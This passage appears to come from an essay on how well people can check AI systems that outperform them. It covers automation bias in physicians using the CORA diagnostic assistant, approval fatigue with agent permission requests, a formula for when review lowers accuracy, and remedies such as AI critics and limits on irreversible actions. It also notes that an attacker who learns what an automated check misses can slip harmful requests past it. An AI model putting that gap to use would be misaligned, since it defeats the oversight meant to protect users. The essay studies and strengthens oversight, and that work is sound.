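Reviewers also tend to accept a machine's advice even when it is wrong, which is called automation bias. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), Parasuraman and Manzey attributed this bias in 2010 to limited attention. People can't examine everything closely, so they check a machine's output less closely than they should.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 46 physicians, who each answered 16 questions about skin conditions. The physicians first answered alone. They then saw the answer from an AI assistant called CORA and the medical sources it cited, judged whether those sources supported the answer, and could change their own answers.

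The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Of 736 decisions, they changed 110 from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong. In the 48 cases where a physician started with the right answer and CORA was wrong, the physician kept the right answer 65% of the time. Chanda and colleagues conclude that the physicians were using judgement and not simply deferring to CORA.

But the physicians would have scored higher by deferring to CORA every time. The published counts imply that CORA was right in 644 of the 736 cases, or 87.5%, about five points better than the physicians did after seeing its answers. CORA ran on Llama 4 Scout, which is far weaker than the best models now available, so the gap might be wider with a newer model.

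Physicians were more likely to accept CORA's advice, right or wrong, when a source seemed to support it. When CORA was right and the physician had been wrong, the physician switched to CORA's answer 77% of the time if at least one source seemed to support it, and 34% of the time otherwise. When CORA was wrong and the physician had been right, the physician resisted the advice in 23 of 25 cases if no source seemed to support it, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did. These last two groups are small, and the researchers didn't assign supportive citations at random, so physicians who already found an answer convincing may have been readier to think that a source supported it.

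*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes an experiment on reading tissue samples in which AI advice did more harm than good. Medical experts estimated whether the share of tumour cells was above or below 25%, then saw an AI's estimate. In 560 assessments they switched sides 67 times, 29 times from wrong to right and 38 times from right to wrong. The paper puts the rate of automation bias at 7%, or 38 out of 560. That figure understates how persuasive wrong advice was, because the 560 include cases in which the AI was right. Time pressure did not change the rate but seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

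Explanations have not solved the problem. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate and visual explanations did not remove the effect. In another study, by Umerenkov and colleagues, explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, although some contained errors. An explanation helps only if the reader can tell whether it is sound or merely plausible, which may take the same expertise as judging the answer.

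### Why people stop reading approval requests

People who have to approve an agent's actions one at a time also face approval fatigue. After enough harmless requests, they click "yes" without reading. They do this partly out of boredom, but it is also a reasonable response when most requests are harmless.

Suppose a programmer receives 1,000 requests a week, one of which is harmful. Reading each for 30 seconds would take more than eight hours. Approving them all unread saves that time and is the right decision for 999 of them. The harm from the remaining request may not appear for months, so the programmer doesn't learn to read more carefully. Experienced Claude Code users turned on full automatic approval more often than new users did, and may have reasoned similarly.

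This is why some products now use an automated check instead, as Claude Code does in auto mode. A program checks the thousandth request as closely as the first. An automated check can also help a person review requests. If it picked out 20 of the 1,000 requests for the programmer to read, and had a 90% chance of including the harmful one, about one in 22 of the requests the programmer read would be harmful, rather than one in 1,000. The programmer would have much more reason to concentrate, and would need only ten minutes a week.

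With the automated check, one harmful request in ten would go through without anyone looking at it, and an attacker who learned what the check misses could raise that share. The check is therefore better than a person who has stopped reading, but not necessarily better than one who still reads.

### When review makes things worse

A reviewer can make two kinds of mistake, and their effects depend on how good the system is. Let a be the share of the system's answers that are right, c the share of wrong answers that the reviewer catches, and w the share of right answers that the reviewer wrongly rejects. The reviewer replaces every rejected answer, and g is the chance that the replacement is right. The share of right answers after review is then

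a(1 − w) + g[aw + (1 − a)c]

The right answers after review are those the reviewer left alone plus the replacements that turned out to be right. The table shows what happens to 10,000 answers when the reviewer rejects 60% of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones, and replaces all the rejected answers with ones that are right 70% of the time.

| Right before review | Wrong answers caught | Right answers rejected | Right after review |
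|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 1,200 of 2,000 | 400 | 8,720 |
| 9,000 | 600 of 1,000 | 450 | 9,285 |
| 9,900 | 60 of 100 | 495 | 9,794 |

The reviewer is equally skilled in every row, but it improves the first two systems and harms the third. It does harm once the system is right more than about 96.6% of the time, because there are then so few wrong answers to catch that the right answers it rejects outweigh them.

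The same formula shows roughly when a physician's veto improves accuracy. On the complex cases, a is 83%, and g is 36% if the physician's own diagnosis replaces the rejected one. If the physician catches 60% of the system's errors, review improves accuracy only if the physician wrongly rejects fewer than 7% of its correct diagnoses. If the physician wrongly rejects 20% of them, accuracy falls to 76%. In TheoPhysEval, even leading experts initially disagreed with several correct answers.

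But mistakes often differ in how much harm they do, and a count of right answers leaves that out. If nobody acts on a rejected answer, the reviewer in the table's last row prevents 60 bad actions and blocks 495 good ones. That is worthwhile if the harm from a bad action is more than about eight times the benefit of a good one, as it is for opening a dam but not for choosing a restaurant. So people may have good reason to keep a veto over a system that is right far more often than they are, provided that doing nothing is safe. It isn't safe for a patient with an untreated infection, for example.

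### Smaller pieces, critics and limits on action

One remedy is to break an answer into pieces that a person can check. This works very well for a formal proof, where each lemma has an exact meaning. In other kinds of answer, every piece can look fine while the whole is wrong. In the cloud-bill example, splitting the job into single commands removed the information the engineer needed to see that deleting the backups was a mistake. CORA's citations were also small, checkable pieces, and when one seemed to support a wrong answer, physicians gave up a right answer in 15 of 23 cases.

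Another way to check an answer is to have a second system criticise the first. Microsoft's diagnostic system does this within a single model, which plays five doctors. One of them, Dr. Challenger, looks for evidence against the diagnosis the others favour. In an earlier version of the study, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), the whole arrangement raised the accuracy of models from several companies by an average of 11 percentage points. That figure doesn't isolate the critic's contribution, but it suggests that a model can usefully criticise its own work.

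The main objection to using an AI critic is that it may have the same blind spots as the system it criticises. Two independent critics that each miss 10% of errors will together miss only 1%, but two copies of one model may miss the same 10%. Using models from different companies should help, though most of them learn from much the same text. The guardrail that Bengio and colleagues propose would be a different kind of model, trained without being rewarded for the consequences of its outputs, but it could also miss a danger absent from its data. And if the critic and the system disagree about something the user doesn't understand, the user still has to decide which to believe.

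People could also accept that they will miss errors, and limit what anyone can do based on an unchecked answer. A company can hold deletions for thirty days, and a hospital can try a new treatment on a few patients first. Such limits don't require anyone to understand the answer, so they are the most dependable of the three remedies when the system is far more capable than its users. But some valuable actions can't be tried on a small scale or undone, such as a transplant, a peace treaty or the release of a modified insect. A trial can also end before the harm appears. A month's trial of a pesticide, for example, might miss harm to bees that takes a season to develop.

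### Measuring how well people check

Researchers could settle much of this by measuring c and w for people who review systems better than themselves, and how both change as the gap in ability grows. They would need several hundred problems with hidden but known answers, and reviewers with different amounts of training. Some reviewers, chosen at random, would see only the system's answer. Others would also see an explanation, a version broken into pieces, or a critique by another model. The researchers would compare each group's results with those of accepting every answer.

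If reviewers still caught most errors and rejected few right answers when the system was far better than they were, the people who trust tools would have strong evidence for their view. If c fell to w or below, reviewers would reject wrong answers no more often than right ones. Their approval would then be no evidence that an answer was right, however carefully they read it.

Finding enough errors to study would be hard. The 48 cases in which CORA was wrong and a physician had been right gave only a rough estimate of how often physicians resist its wrong answers, with a 95% confidence interval from 51% to 78%. A system that is right 99% of the time would have to answer about 4,800 questions to make 48 mistakes. Researchers could plant errors, but invented mistakes may be easier to spot than those a superhuman system makes. Old answers that reviewers accepted, but that a formal proof or later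 experiment has since shown to be wrong, would be more realistic.

Microsoft plans a hospital study in Boston in which patients will talk to its system and researchers will compare its assessments with those of physicians working independently. The comparison will show which is more accurate with real patients. To measure how much a physician's veto helps, the researchers would also have to show physicians the system's diagnosis and record what they change.

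No such experiment can cover a thirty-year plan or a national policy directly, because nobody has the right answers to compare with. Researchers would have to extrapolate from problems they can score, which tend to be the easiest to check.
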